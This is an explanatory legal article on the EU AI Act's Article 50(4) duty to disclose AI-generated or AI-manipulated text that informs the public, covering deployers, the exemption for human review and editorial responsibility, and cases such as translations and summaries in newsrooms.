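# The EU AI Act's disclosure rule for AI-generated text that informs the public, and its effect on news media

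## The rule and whom it binds

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 50 requires the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them to tell people, in certain cases, that they are dealing with AI or with something AI has produced. Since 2 August 2026, it has required newspapers, public bodies, companies and others to disclose when AI generated or altered a text they publish to inform the public. They do not have to disclose this if the text had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

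The rule on text is the second subparagraph of Article 50(4). In the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, it applies to "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority. A deployer whose system generates or manipulates text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose the text's artificial origin. There are two exceptions. The first covers use that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences, which will rarely matter to a newsroom. The second, which is relevant to publishers, has two conditions: the text must have gone through "human review or editorial control", and an individual or a legal entity, such as a company, must have editorial responsibility for publishing it.

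The exemption requires editorial responsibility as well as either human review or editorial control. The Commission's short summaries don't make this clear. The overview page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* lists public-interest texts "without human review or editorial control" among the things deployers must disclose. It doesn't mention editorial responsibility, so a publisher who relied on that line would miss that requirement.

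The fullest official reading of Article 50 is a set of guidelines dated 20 July 2026, annexed to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). In them, the Commission says the article is meant to reduce deception, misinformation, fraud and manipulation at scale, and to help people make informed decisions about what they read and see. The text rule depends on how a text was produced, so an accurate AI-written report needs a disclosure as much as a false one does. A disclosure does not make an otherwise unlawful text lawful, and the publisher must still meet any other transparency duties under EU or national law.

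### The four duties of Article 50

The Commission counts four transparency duties in Article 50, one in each of its first four paragraphs. The fourth duty has two parts, one for deepfakes and one for AI-generated text that informs the public. Deepfakes are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do | Towards whom |
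|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design interactive systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI | People interacting with the system |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin | People exposed to the output |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Give notice that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is in operation | People exposed to the system |
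| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | People who see, hear or read the content |

Several of these duties can apply to the same text. If a newspaper uses a commercial AI system to write a report on a council election, the system's provider must put a machine-readable mark in the output, and the newspaper must tell its readers that the report is AI-generated, unless the exemption applies. The mark does not fulfil the newspaper's duty, because the European Commission expects a disclosure that people can perceive without special technical tools. An editor's review can release the newspaper from the text rule, but the provider must still mark the output, because Article 50(2) has no exception for reviewed text.

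### Why a newsroom is normally a deployer

The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. A company that sells a writing assistant is a provider, and a newspaper whose editors write with it is a deployer.

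Whether a newsroom is a deployer depends mainly on the word "authority", which the European Commission explains as responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, including its outputs. This does not require technical control. A newsroom that decides what its tool is for is the deployer, even if it has no insight into the underlying model and cannot change it. The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from Article 50, so a publisher that runs a freely downloadable system on its own servers has the same duty as one that pays for a subscription.

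Some publishers will be both providers and deployers. This happens when an organisation builds a generative system in-house, or modifies an existing one (the Commission's example is new training data), and puts it into service under its own name. Such a publisher must mark the system's output in machine-readable form, in addition to making any disclosure it owes readers.

Within a media company, the duty to disclose rests on the company. Employees who act under its instructions and control are not separate deployers, and the Commission names journalists among its examples. A reporter who drafts a story with the newspaper's AI tool therefore has no personal duty to disclose. The Commission's guidelines do not directly address a reporter who quietly uses a private chatbot account against house rules. That reporter is hardly following instructions but is still working for the publisher, and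 the Commission assigns any use on behalf of a professional deployer to that deployer, so the publisher probably remains responsible.

Freelancers raise a similar problem. According to the European Commission, a company remains the deployer when contractors or freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. This plainly covers a freelancer who works a shift on the newspaper's desk with the newspaper's tools, but less clearly covers one who writes an article at home with a personal AI subscription and sells the finished text. In the nearest example in the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertising agency, without deciding or controlling whether and how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. If the same reasoning holds for journalism, the freelancer is the deployer, since freelance work counts as professional activity, and the newspaper is not.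 Oddly, a newspaper that sets detailed terms for its freelancers' use of AI would then come closer to being a deployer than one that sets none, because it exercises more control.

Private individuals fall outside the rule only when their use is both personal and non-professional. Anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit from an activity is acting professionally, so the rule would cover the author of a paid political newsletter. Audience size is not part of this test. The Commission says the deployer's duties do not apply to deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity. By the same logic, a private person could post AI-written political commentary to a large following without having to disclose the use of AI.

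### Publishers abroad, platforms and broadcasters

Article 2 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* page reproduces, covers deployers established or located in the Union and those in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Read literally, the second part could cover almost any news site with a European reader. The European Commission interprets it more narrowly. The text rule applies to a publisher outside the EU if it foresees that people will use its output in the Union, for instance because it directs or authorises distribution there, but not if the text reaches European audiences through channels that the publisher could not foresee and does not control.

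It is unclear how much this narrows the rule's reach in practice. The Commission's examples of foreseen distribution include posting deepfakes on the globally accessible internet, which is a low threshold. A New York newspaper that sells subscriptions in Germany is clearly covered. A small-town American news site with no European edition and a handful of European visitors seems to be exempt under the foresight test, but would be covered if posting on the open internet is enough. The guidelines give no example of a foreign text publisher that would resolve this conflict.

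Companies that only pass on other people's content are not deployers under the Act's definition, because they had no authority over the use of the AI system that produced it. The Commission names hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters that only disseminate or transmit third-party content. Adding a label to that content does not make them deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve existing marks and labels, and to help people detect AI content where this is proportionate and technically feasible, but the Act does not require them to do so. They may still have labelling duties under other law or professional codes.

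A platform operator loses its immunity when it uses an AI system under its own authority for its own professional purposes, because it is then a deployer like any other.

The European Commission adds a duty of care over the label for deployers whose text passes through a long chain of distribution. They should take proportionate measures, such as contract terms with distributing partners, so that the label appears when the intended audience first encounters the text. News agencies are an obvious case, though the guidelines do not mention them. An agency that sends out an AI-written market report is the deployer, and a newspaper site that runs the report unaltered from an automatic feed appears to be only a transmitter. The agency would therefore need contracts that require the newspaper to keep the label. If the newspaper uses its own AI system to shorten the report, the newspaper becomes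 the deployer of the shortened version.

### What binds and what only guides

Many of these answers come from the Commission, not the legislature, so their legal weight matters. *EU AI Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Orrick, explains how the three documents rank. The Act creates binding obligations, and the guidelines interpret it without binding anyone. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code), published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way for signatories to demonstrate compliance, but signing it is not conclusive evidence that they comply.

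The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Until the Court rules, a national authority or court may therefore read "deployer" or "editorial responsibility" differently from the Commission. The guidelines are non-binding but will still influence enforcement in practice. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, another law firm's commentary, describes them as meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, and Article 99(1) of the Act requires member states to take Commission guidelines into account when they implement their penalty rules. The Commission also calls the guidelines a first interpretation, which it may amend or withdraw in light of experience.

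On 20 July the European Commission approved the content of its draft *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). According to the covering note, formal adoption would follow once all language versions were available, and the guidelines would be applicable "only from that moment". The text rule therefore took effect on 2 August while its official interpretation was still formally a draft. The guidelines' download page, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted but gives no date of formal adoption. It offers versions in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, with Romanian missing. This uncertainty makes little difference to publishers, since the Act applied throughout and the guidelines would not have bound a court even after adoption.

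The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have both assessed the Code as adequate, according to the European Commission's FAQ page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The guidelines recommend adherence as a "legally certain" way of showing compliance. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives such codes less weight. Its Recital 41 describes them as having "limited legal effect" and denies them a presumption of conformity, which would treat anyone who follows them as complying with the law. A signatory can expect supervisors to measure it against the Code, but it cannot be sure that a court would accept adherence as sufficient.

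### When the rule began to apply

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, with no grace period for deployers. The confusion about dates comes from the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. It added Article 111(4), which gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), the paragraph on machine-readable marks. The European Union explained in recital 38 that the extra four months were meant to let those providers adapt without disrupting the market. Neither the recital nor Article 111(4) mentions deployers or the text rule.

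Some coverage nevertheless presented December as the date for Article 50 as a whole. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), writing in May about the provisional political agreement, gave 2 December as "the Article 50 transparency and watermarking deadline". Its fuller account mentioned providers of generative AI, but a publisher who read only the headline points could easily have concluded that labels were not required until December. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a law firm's note from August, distinguished the two dates and advised deployers to ask their suppliers how they marked output and whether they were relying on the transition. This was sensible advice because, for four months, a newsroom could be required to tell readers that a text was AI-generated even though the AI provider did not yet have to mark it.

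It is unclear whether the transition period covers AI tools that publishers built purely for internal use. Article 111(4) refers only to systems "placed on the market" before 2 August, while the European Commission describes the same relief as covering systems placed on the market or put into service. An internal tool is much better described as put into service than as placed on the market, so a publisher who waited until December to mark such a tool's output was relying more on the Commission's wording than on the law's.

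### Text from before 2 August 2026

Under point 154 of the guidelines, the cut-off for labelling AI-generated or manipulated text depends on when the text is published. Text published before 2 August 2026 needs no retroactive label. Text published on or after that date needs one even if AI generated it earlier, unless the exemption applies. This affects newsrooms because they keep drafts, prepared obituaries and large archives. For example, the rule covers an AI-written explainer that was stored in the content system in June and went online in September. The European Commission chose a more lenient test for deepfakes, which depends only on when AI generated or manipulated them.

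The Commission's FAQ is looser. It states that content "generated prior to 2 August 2026" needs no retroactive labelling, and it sets no condition on when the content is published. Under that wording, the June explainer would be exempt. Outside commentators also word the exemption differently. The *AI Act update* from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, follows point 154 in referring to content "generated and published" before the date. The law firm Cobalt says the exemption covers content that "entered circulation" before the date, which also depends on publication.

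Point 154 is safer to follow than the FAQ. It deals specifically with text, whereas the FAQ covers all kinds of content in one sentence. It also fits the Act better, because the text rule applies to text "which is published" and does not specify when the AI system must have produced it. Neither document binds a court, so a publisher who relied on the FAQ would still have an argument, but only a weak one.

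Point 154 leaves open whether a republished article needs a label. If a newspaper reruns an AI-written article from July in October, its first publication before the 2 August cut-off supports leaving it unlabelled, but it is also an older text being published after that date. If the newspaper has AI update the article for October, at least the new passages are first published after the cut-off and fall under the rule. The European Commission encourages deployers to label older content where possible, but publishers do not have to go back through their archives to do so.

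## Which texts need a disclosure

A text needs a disclosure only if it meets four conditions. An AI system must have generated or manipulated it, someone must have published it, its purpose must be to inform the public, and its subject must be a matter of public interest. A text that fails any of these needs no disclosure under the text rule, so its publisher does not need the exemption. Points 130 and 131 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the conditions and give four examples of texts the rule covers and four of texts it doesn't. Ordinary political reporting clearly meets the last three conditions, so newsrooms' doubts will mostly be about how much AI work makes a text "manipulated".

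### Generated or manipulated by AI

Point 130 refers readers to Section 4.2.1 for the meaning of "generate or manipulate", but that section deals with machine-readable marks and defines neither word. The European Commission probably meant Section 4.1.1, which defines both. An AI system generates content when it produces synthetic material, for example in response to a prompt. It manipulates content when it alters something that already exists, whether or not the original was synthetic. The distinction has little practical effect on the text rule, which requires a disclosure in both cases.

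A text may need a disclosure even if AI produced only part of it. The Commission counts mixtures of human and AI material as synthetic content under Article 50(2), the paragraph on machine-readable marks. Its examples for the text rule include a lifestyle article in which AI manipulated only some parts. A reporter therefore doesn't avoid the rule by writing the opening paragraphs and leaving the rest to a chatbot.

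It is harder to say how much AI involvement triggers the rule. Almost two years before the guidelines appeared, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated journalism*, asked when AI is used "enough" for a text to count as manipulated. They proposed disclosure whenever AI writes part of an article's substance or a journalist merely paraphrases what AI wrote, but not when journalists use AI only for research. The Act's wording supports their exception for research, because the rule applies to a system that generates or manipulates the text "which is published", and a reporter's background notes are not published.

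It is less clear whether the rule covers paraphrase, because the Commission defines manipulation as a change an AI system makes to a text, which leaves out a journalist's changes to AI-generated text. If a reporter changes a few words but keeps most of the AI system's sentences, the result is still a mixture of human and AI text, and the rule should apply. A reporter who reads an AI draft, closes it and writes the story afresh has probably published a human text, even if the structure came from the AI system.

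### Whether ordinary editing counts

Most newsroom software now includes some AI, so it matters whether light editing triggers the rule. Article 50(2) exempts providers from marking output where their system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the deployer's input or its meaning. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond that if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent.

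Article 50(4) contains no such exception, and the guidelines do not add one for text. They do address minor changes in the case of deepfakes. Under point 116, changes to existing images or recordings such as colour correction or noise removal might not turn them into deepfakes. The European Commission's FAQ mentions standard editing only in connection with the providers' duty.

A strict reader can argue that the omission was deliberate, because the legislature included an exception for minor editing two paragraphs earlier. It would have had little reason to write that exception unless editing could otherwise count as generating or manipulating content. On this view, a human-written article needs a disclosure even if an AI tool has only corrected its punctuation, unless the exemption applies. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), a law firm's note on the May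 draft of the guidelines, describes the rule as covering "AI-edited" text, which would lead to the same result if taken literally.

However, "manipulated" ordinarily means more than "corrected", and readers would learn nothing useful about where a text came from if every spell-checked article carried a label. Point 136 of the guidelines, which covers AI changes made after an editor has signed off a text, also gives the lenient reading some support. It first refers to any use of AI to modify, supplement or reformulate the content, but the European Commission concludes that a "substantive" AI intervention at that stage voids the exemption. If a trivial correction cannot void the exemption, it would be strange for the same correction to bring a human-written text under the rule.

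The lenient reading is probably right, but it is an inference that a court could reject. That reading gives the following results for common newsroom tasks.

Spell-checking, grammar correction and accurate interview transcription should fall outside the rule, as should minor polishing that doesn't change the text's substance, style or message. The Commission lists all of these as exempt under Article 50(2), but extending the exemptions to Article 50(4) is an inference.

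Text rewritten by AI probably needs a disclosure. The guidelines require providers to mark text that AI has paraphrased or rewritten in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning, and there is little reason to treat such text as manipulated under the provider's duty but not the publisher's. This is also an inference, though a much safer one. Conversion to house style is a borderline case. The Commission accepts edits that bring a text into line with "sectoral practices", which could include a newspaper's rules on titles and numerals, but not material changes of style. Changing "per cent" to "%" is therefore acceptable, but making a court report conversational is not.

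The rule covers AI-generated summaries. The Commission's first example of a covered text is an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The bullet points that many news sites now place above their stories are the same kind of text. The summary is a new text, so it is not exempt just because a journalist wrote and checked the original article.

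The guidelines do not discuss headline suggestions. An AI-written headline that reports a decision or an event informs readers as much as a sentence in the story does. If an editor chooses from a tool's suggestions and checks the headline against the article, the exemption will usually apply and no disclosure will be needed. Headlines that a system writes or swaps automatically after publication probably do need a disclosure, but it is unclear whether it should cover the headline alone or the whole article.

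### Translation

Translation is the most puzzling case because the Commission's July guidelines treat it in two different ways. Under Article 50(2), they list AI-generated translations of text among the standard edits and minor alterations that providers do not have to mark. Under Article 50(4), they give an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example of a text that qualifies for the exemption, because the translation "has undergone human review". Translation would not need an exemption if it also counted as standard editing under Article 50(4).

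The Commission changed its position on translations during the consultation. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the draft of 8 May treated AI translations, like summaries, as substantive changes that require marking. The July text moved translations to the exempt list but kept the requirement for summaries. Legal commentary on the final version has mostly reported the result for providers. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* describes translation as outside the marking duty, without qualification. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* refers to "basic translation", which is narrower than the Commission's wording.

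One way to reconcile the two passages is to read Article 50(2) and Article 50(4) separately. The exception in Article 50(2) concerns what the maker of a translation tool must build into it, and doesn't affect what a publisher must tell readers. On this reading, an unreviewed AI translation of a political story would need a disclosure, and the translation in the Commission's example is exempt only because a person reviewed it. Lara Translate's *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation* takes this position, as does Locize's *Is machine-translated content "AI-generated" under the EU AI Act?* (2026), which describes Article 50(4) as narrow "but alive for translation". Both companies sell software for translating and reviewing text, so they benefit from a reading that makes human review valuable. Even so, this reading fits the Act best, because the exception appears only in Article 50(2).

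A publisher could instead argue that a faithful translation is not "manipulated" text, because it changes only the language and keeps the journalist's facts, opinions and argument. On this view, the Commission's example is correct but redundant, since the reviewed translation would need no disclosure even without the review. The example might be left over from the May draft, when the Commission still regarded translation as a substantive change. Locize weakens that explanation by presenting the example as part of the July changes. If that is correct, the Commission wrote both passages with its new position in mind.

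The remaining possibility is that the answer depends on how closely the translation follows the source. Locize points out that a translation that condenses the source or changes its angle may go beyond standard editing, and McCann FitzGerald's word "basic" suggests a similar limit. The Commission's example could then concern freer translations, while close ones need neither review nor disclosure. But the example refers simply to a translation of a human-written article, so this reading adds a condition that the Commission did not state.

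The stricter reading, which separates the two paragraphs, seems the best of the three, both because of the wording and because machine translation can mislead readers. The machine chooses every sentence, and an error in a negation or a number can reverse the meaning of a report without any sign to the reader. A newspaper that publishes an unchecked machine translation of its political coverage in English should therefore label it. The opposite view is arguable, but a publisher relying on it would have to explain why the Commission's only example of translation under the text rule doesn't count against it.

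### Published

The European Commission considers a text published if it is accessible to an "indeterminate, fairly large number of unrelated, potential readers", at the same time or one after another, whether or not they pay. It does not consider a text published if access is restricted to specific people in a closed, private group, or if the group is too small or insignificant. The rule therefore does not cover private correspondence or internal company communications. This condition fits the Commission's stated concern with deception and manipulation at scale.

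The wording comes from European broadcasting and copyright law. The guidelines cite five judgments "by way of analogy", none of them about AI or newspapers. The oldest is the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Mediakabel BV v Commissariaat voor de Media* (2005). Mediakabel, a Dutch company, let its subscribers order films for a separate fee and watch them at set times, using an individual key. It argued that this was a service on individual demand, and so exempt from the rules on television. The Court disagreed. It held that television is intended for the public, meaning "an indeterminate number of potential television viewers", and that a service open to a limited number of paying subscribers could still meet that description.

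In the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-306/05* (2006), a Spanish collecting society objected to a hotel that supplied television to its rooms without permission from the works' authors. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV in Hotel Rooms Constitutes Communication to the Public*, the Court took its definition of the public from *Mediakabel* and reasoned that hotel guests replace one another quickly, so a fairly large number of people are involved over time. It did not matter that each guest watched in a private room.

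In *GEMA v GL*, a 2024 judgment about television in rented apartments, the Court of Justice required a minimum audience for a "public" and excluded groups that are "too small or insignificant", as Curell's *The Court of Justice clarifies the concept of “communication to the public”* explains. The Commission uses the same phrase.

These cases explain why an article behind a paywall counts as published. Anyone can buy a subscription, so the number of potential readers is open even if few people pay. The guidelines cite only paragraph 33 of *Mediakabel*, but paragraph 32 is more relevant. There the Court dismissed the personal access code as irrelevant because all subscribers received the broadcast at the same moment. That reasoning does not fit newspaper readers, who open an article at different times, but the hotel judgment does, because it counts people who come one after another.

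The analogy is limited because the copyright cases decide whether authors should be paid, and they sometimes depend on whether an audience is "new". The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Further guidances from the EUCJ on what constitutes a communication* reports that in *GEMA v GL* the Court distinguished long-term tenants, who are not a new public, from short-term holiday guests, who can be. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-127/24* (2026) held that a retirement home does not communicate broadcasts to the public when it relays them to residents' rooms. A publisher should not conclude from these rulings that an AI-written newsletter for a large residential complex is unpublished, because whether a musical work needs another licence has little to do with whether readers should know that AI wrote their news.

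Membership newsletters are a borderline case. If a trade union emails an AI-written political briefing to 40,000 members, the briefing is probably published, even though it goes to specific people on a list, because the members are numerous and mostly strangers to each other, and others can join. A company's intranet seems to be treated differently even if it has as many readers, because the Commission excludes internal communications without setting an upper limit on their audience. An expensive policy newsletter with 30 clients might or might not count as published, because its potential readership is open but its actual readership may be insignificant.

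Under the guidelines, a news summary that a chatbot produces for one user, and that only this user can see, is not published. The text rule therefore does not seem to apply to answers from a newspaper's chatbot trained on or connected to its archive, even if a thousand readers ask about the same election and receive nearly the same answer. The provider's separate duty to make clear that readers are dealing with AI may still apply. If the newspaper puts the most popular answers on an open page, it has published them. The same reasoning would exclude a translation that a reader generates with a button on the page, but not one that the site stores and serves to later readers.

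### Informing the public

The text must also aim to inform, which the European Commission interprets as intending to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Because opinions are included, an AI-written editorial or political column is covered in the same way as a news report. The condition presumably exists because readers rely on such texts when they form their own judgments. The Commission's first example of a text outside the rule is a fantasy novel, which readers do not normally rely on in this way.

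The form of publication does not determine whether a text needs a disclosure. The guidelines list an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change among the texts that do not qualify for the exemption, because nobody competent reviewed it. The Commission evidently assumes that the text rule covers such a book. By the same logic, a novel set during a climate disaster should fall outside the rule, since its purpose is to tell a story, even if readers learn something from it.

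It is harder to tell whether satire needs an ordinary disclosure. The Act allows a lighter form of disclosure for deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but the subparagraph on text has no such provision. Read literally, the rule requires an ordinary disclosure for an AI-written satirical column about a minister, because the column communicates an opinion on politics. A publisher could argue that the column's purpose is to amuse, and the guidelines do not settle the question.

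Short texts that do not materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, such as a button reading "More on this story", cannot inform the public. But even a four-word text can report a fact, as "Council rejects school merger" does. The Commission exempts AI providers from adding machine-readable marks to image captions because they are short outputs, but a news caption that identifies a politician and describes what she is doing conveys facts. If AI wrote that caption and nobody reviewed it, the newspaper might have to disclose that AI wrote it, even though the provider did not have to mark it.

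### Matters of public interest

The text's subject must be relevant to society at large and merit public debate or scrutiny at local, national, EU or international level. The European Commission lists politics, public administration and services, justice and law enforcement, fundamental rights, public security, public health, the environment and consumer safety. It also includes any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that may be a relevant subject of public debate. Stephenson Harwood calls this description broad. It covers most of the news pages in a general newspaper. The condition reflects the Commission's wider concern with democratic processes and trust in society.

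Piasecki and colleagues had doubted that a workable test was possible. If public interest depends on the number of readers, a publisher cannot know in advance whether an article qualifies, since any article may spread on social media. A test based on topic is easier to apply, but newsrooms have to sort their output and argue over borderline cases. Piasecki and colleagues suggested that always labelling AI-generated news could be more effective. The Commission chose a test based on topic, with the caveat that matters of public interest can change over time and from one context to another. For example, an AI-written page on reservoir levels might attract a great deal of debate in a drought but none in a wet year.

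In the Commission's examples, a text's subject matters more than the type of outlet that publishes it. The rule covers a lifestyle website when it compares the effects of diets on a particular disease in middle-aged women. It also covers a listed company when it publishes corporate reports with information for investors, and a meteorological institute when it uses social media to warn of storms and advise on precautions. The Commission gives no example of a routine weather forecast, which hardly merits public debate, though forecasts are also a public service in many countries.

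The list does not mention sport. The score of an amateur football match is not ordinarily a matter for public scrutiny, so the rule probably doesn't cover an automated result or a plain match report. It would cover a report on doping, violence in the stands or a club's request for public money. An automated system that writes both kinds of story from the same feed therefore needs to distinguish between them or label everything.

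The Commission places AI-manipulated advertisements and product descriptions outside the rule, as long as they make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. It does not expressly say that the rule covers advertisements with such claims, but it seems to follow that the rule can cover them if they also meet its other conditions. An advertisement claiming that a supplement lowers blood pressure, for example, presents a supposed fact about health to a large audience, so the advertiser should assume that the rule applies.

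### Covered and uncovered texts

The classifications below assume that a professional deployer used AI and that the text had no human review or editorial control. "Guidelines" marks the Commission's examples, and "reasoned" marks inferences from its tests.

| Text | Disclosure needed? | Deciding point | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a human-written newspaper article on a town council decision | Yes | A summary is a generated text in its own right | Guidelines |
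| AI-generated storm warning with safety advice on a meteorological institute's social media profile | Yes | Informs the public about a danger | Guidelines |
| Lifestyle article comparing diets and a disease, with parts manipulated by AI | Yes | Public health; partial manipulation is enough | Guidelines |
| AI-manipulated corporate report for investors on a listed company's website | Yes | Financial matters can be of public interest | Guidelines |
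| Unchecked AI translation of a human-written political article | Probably | The Commission exempts a translation because of its human review | Reasoned |
| AI-manipulated advertisement with health claims | Probably | The exclusion for advertising does not extend to such claims | Reasoned |
| Human-written council report after an AI spell-check | Probably not | A minor correction is not manipulation | Reasoned |
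| AI-generated result of an amateur football match | Probably not | No evident matter for public debate | Reasoned |
| AI-manipulated product description without health, safety or sustainability claims | No | Ordinary advertising | Guidelines |
| AI-generated fantasy novel | No | Does not aim to inform the public | Guidelines |
| Chatbot's news summary, visible only to the user who asked for it | No | Not published | Guidelines |
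| Consultant's AI-manipulated compliance advice to a client | No | Not published | Guidelines, though the deciding point is reasoned |

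## Human review or editorial control, the exemption's first condition

A text that meets all four conditions for disclosure needs no label if the exemption applies. Either human review or editorial control meets the exemption's first condition, but the exemption also requires the second, editorial responsibility. For example, an AI-written article that someone carefully corrects for an anonymous website has had human review, but it still needs a label if nobody has taken responsibility for publishing it.

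### Review and control

In point 134 of its guidelines, the European Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement about the subject. It gives academic peer review as an example. The review must at least include fact-checking, so an editor who reads an AI draft carefully for tone and structure but does not check its figures has not met this definition.

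The guidelines do not specify how much fact-checking is enough. A strict reading could require a check of every factual claim, but the Commission adds that its definitions are without prejudice to media companies' existing procedures and professional standards, which suggests that ordinary journalistic checking is enough. The Commission also does not explain "relevant knowledge". A reporter who covers the council surely has it for a council story, but a sports editor on night duty might not have it for an article on hospital finances.

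The Commission describes editorial control as "control exercised in practice by a responsible editorial entity", such as an editor-in-chief, with the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance of a text. The editor must be able to do so on substantive grounds, including whether the facts are right and the sources trustworthy. Fact-checking is part of both definitions. Review has to include it, while an editor exercising control has to be able to change or stop a text because of the results. An editor can presumably rely on a reporter's checks, as editors do with human-written copy.

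A newsroom can have human review without editorial control, or the reverse. A freelance fact-checker with no say over publication provides only review. An editor-in-chief who knows little about water engineering, but questions the reporter about sources and cuts a weak claim, exercises editorial control without being a competent reviewer. It is less clear whether the condition is met if the fact-checker finds three errors and the newspaper publishes the draft unchanged, a case the guidelines do not address. The text has literally undergone human review, but a publisher that ignored its own reviewer would struggle to persuade a court that the review was more than a formality.

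Legal commentary sometimes merges human review and editorial control. The law firm Ropes & Gray writes that someone with relevant expertise must go through the text, and that this person must also be identifiable and able to approve, change or reject it. Following this standard is safe, but it is stricter than the Commission's, which requires expertise only for review and authority only for control. *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), the Media and Journalism Research Center's study of how newsrooms apply the rule, distinguishes between review and control in its project description.

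Research on journalism makes a similar distinction. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) defines editorial authority as the combination of decision rights, "epistemic warrant" (roughly, good grounds for what one publishes) and responsibility. These correspond closely to the AI Act's control, review and editorial responsibility. An editor needs all three under the paper's definition, while the Act requires editorial responsibility and either review or control.

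### Checks that do not count

Point 135 of the European Commission's guidelines lists checks that cannot meet the condition: superficial or purely formal checks such as spelling and grammar correction, the mere existence of an editorial policy, automated review, and cursory approval by someone who does not engage with the substance. The Commission does not give its reasons.

Checking grammar does not catch false sentences, which are usually grammatical in AI drafts. A policy is not evidence that staff followed it for a particular article. Automated review fails because the Act requires human review, and because software has no editorial authority of its own. Cursory approval fails because the Commission requires control "exercised in practice", and an editor who clicks "publish" without considering the text has not exercised any. This failure is the least obvious, since the editor may have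 all the necessary authority.

Law firms read this part of the guidelines similarly. Ropes & Gray says a skim read is not enough, and Reed Smith distinguishes human review from "a quick once-over". Neither the guidelines nor the firms set a minimum time. A fast review is not necessarily cursory, since an experienced court reporter might properly verify a four-sentence item in two minutes.

On this point, newsrooms should work from the guidelines rather than the European Commission's shorter FAQ, which leaves out the statement that fact-checking is the minimum for human review. The FAQ lists only superficial, formal and procedural checks as insufficient, so a publisher who read nothing else could believe that an automated fact-check was enough.

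Proving afterwards that a review took place is difficult. The Media and Journalism Research Center points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a newsroom complies, because compliance depends on its internal process. Labrador CMS, which sells publishing software, offers to log journalists' edits to AI drafts as an audit trail for the exemption. Such a log is useful but can mislead in both directions, since an editor may check an accurate draft against its sources and change nothing, or make many punctuation changes without checking the facts. A short note of which sources the reviewer consulted would be better evidence, but it would add paperwork. The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists (2026) objected to more paperwork in *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen*, when the Code was in draft.

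### AI changes after approval

Publishing systems can change an article after an editor has approved it, for example by writing a new headline, adding a summary, shortening the text for an app or updating it as news comes in. Under point 136 of the guidelines, any "substantive" AI intervention after review or control voids the exemption. The rule follows from the exemption's purpose, which is to exempt text from disclosure when a person has considered it.

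The European Commission does not define "substantive". Stephenson Harwood paraphrases it as "material", which adds little. The nearest guidance is the Commission's account of standard editing under Article 50(2), which excludes changes that materially affect meaning, style or intent. By that measure, an automatic spelling correction does not affect the exemption, but an AI system that changes "may close" to "will close" has made a substantive change.

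A headline that a system writes after approval falls under this rule. But if an editor approves five headlines and the system displays whichever attracts the most clicks, the exemption should still apply, because the system only selects from approved headlines.

When a system adds an unreviewed AI summary to an AI-drafted article that an editor has checked, point 136 can be read as voiding the exemption for both. The publisher can argue that the summary is a separate text, as the Commission treats it in its town council example, and label only the summary. That argument seems reasonable for a summary in its own box, but it is much less convincing for an AI-written paragraph inserted into the article's body, because readers could not tell which part no one had checked.

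Each automatic update raises the same difficulty. If an AI system adds a paragraph to a live election report whenever new results arrive, a person must review each addition or the report needs a label.

A publisher can avoid most of these problems by running the AI step before approval. Where that is impossible, a second approval should restore the exemption. The guidelines do not mention this, but a person will then have reviewed the text that readers will see. A reviewer who has already checked the rest should be able to concentrate on the changed passages and whether they still fit the article.

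### One council story, four outcomes

Suppose a town council votes to consult residents on closing the swimming pool. A newspaper uses AI to draft a report from the minutes, and the draft wrongly states that the council has voted to close the pool. The newspaper's publisher holds editorial responsibility, so only the first condition is in doubt.

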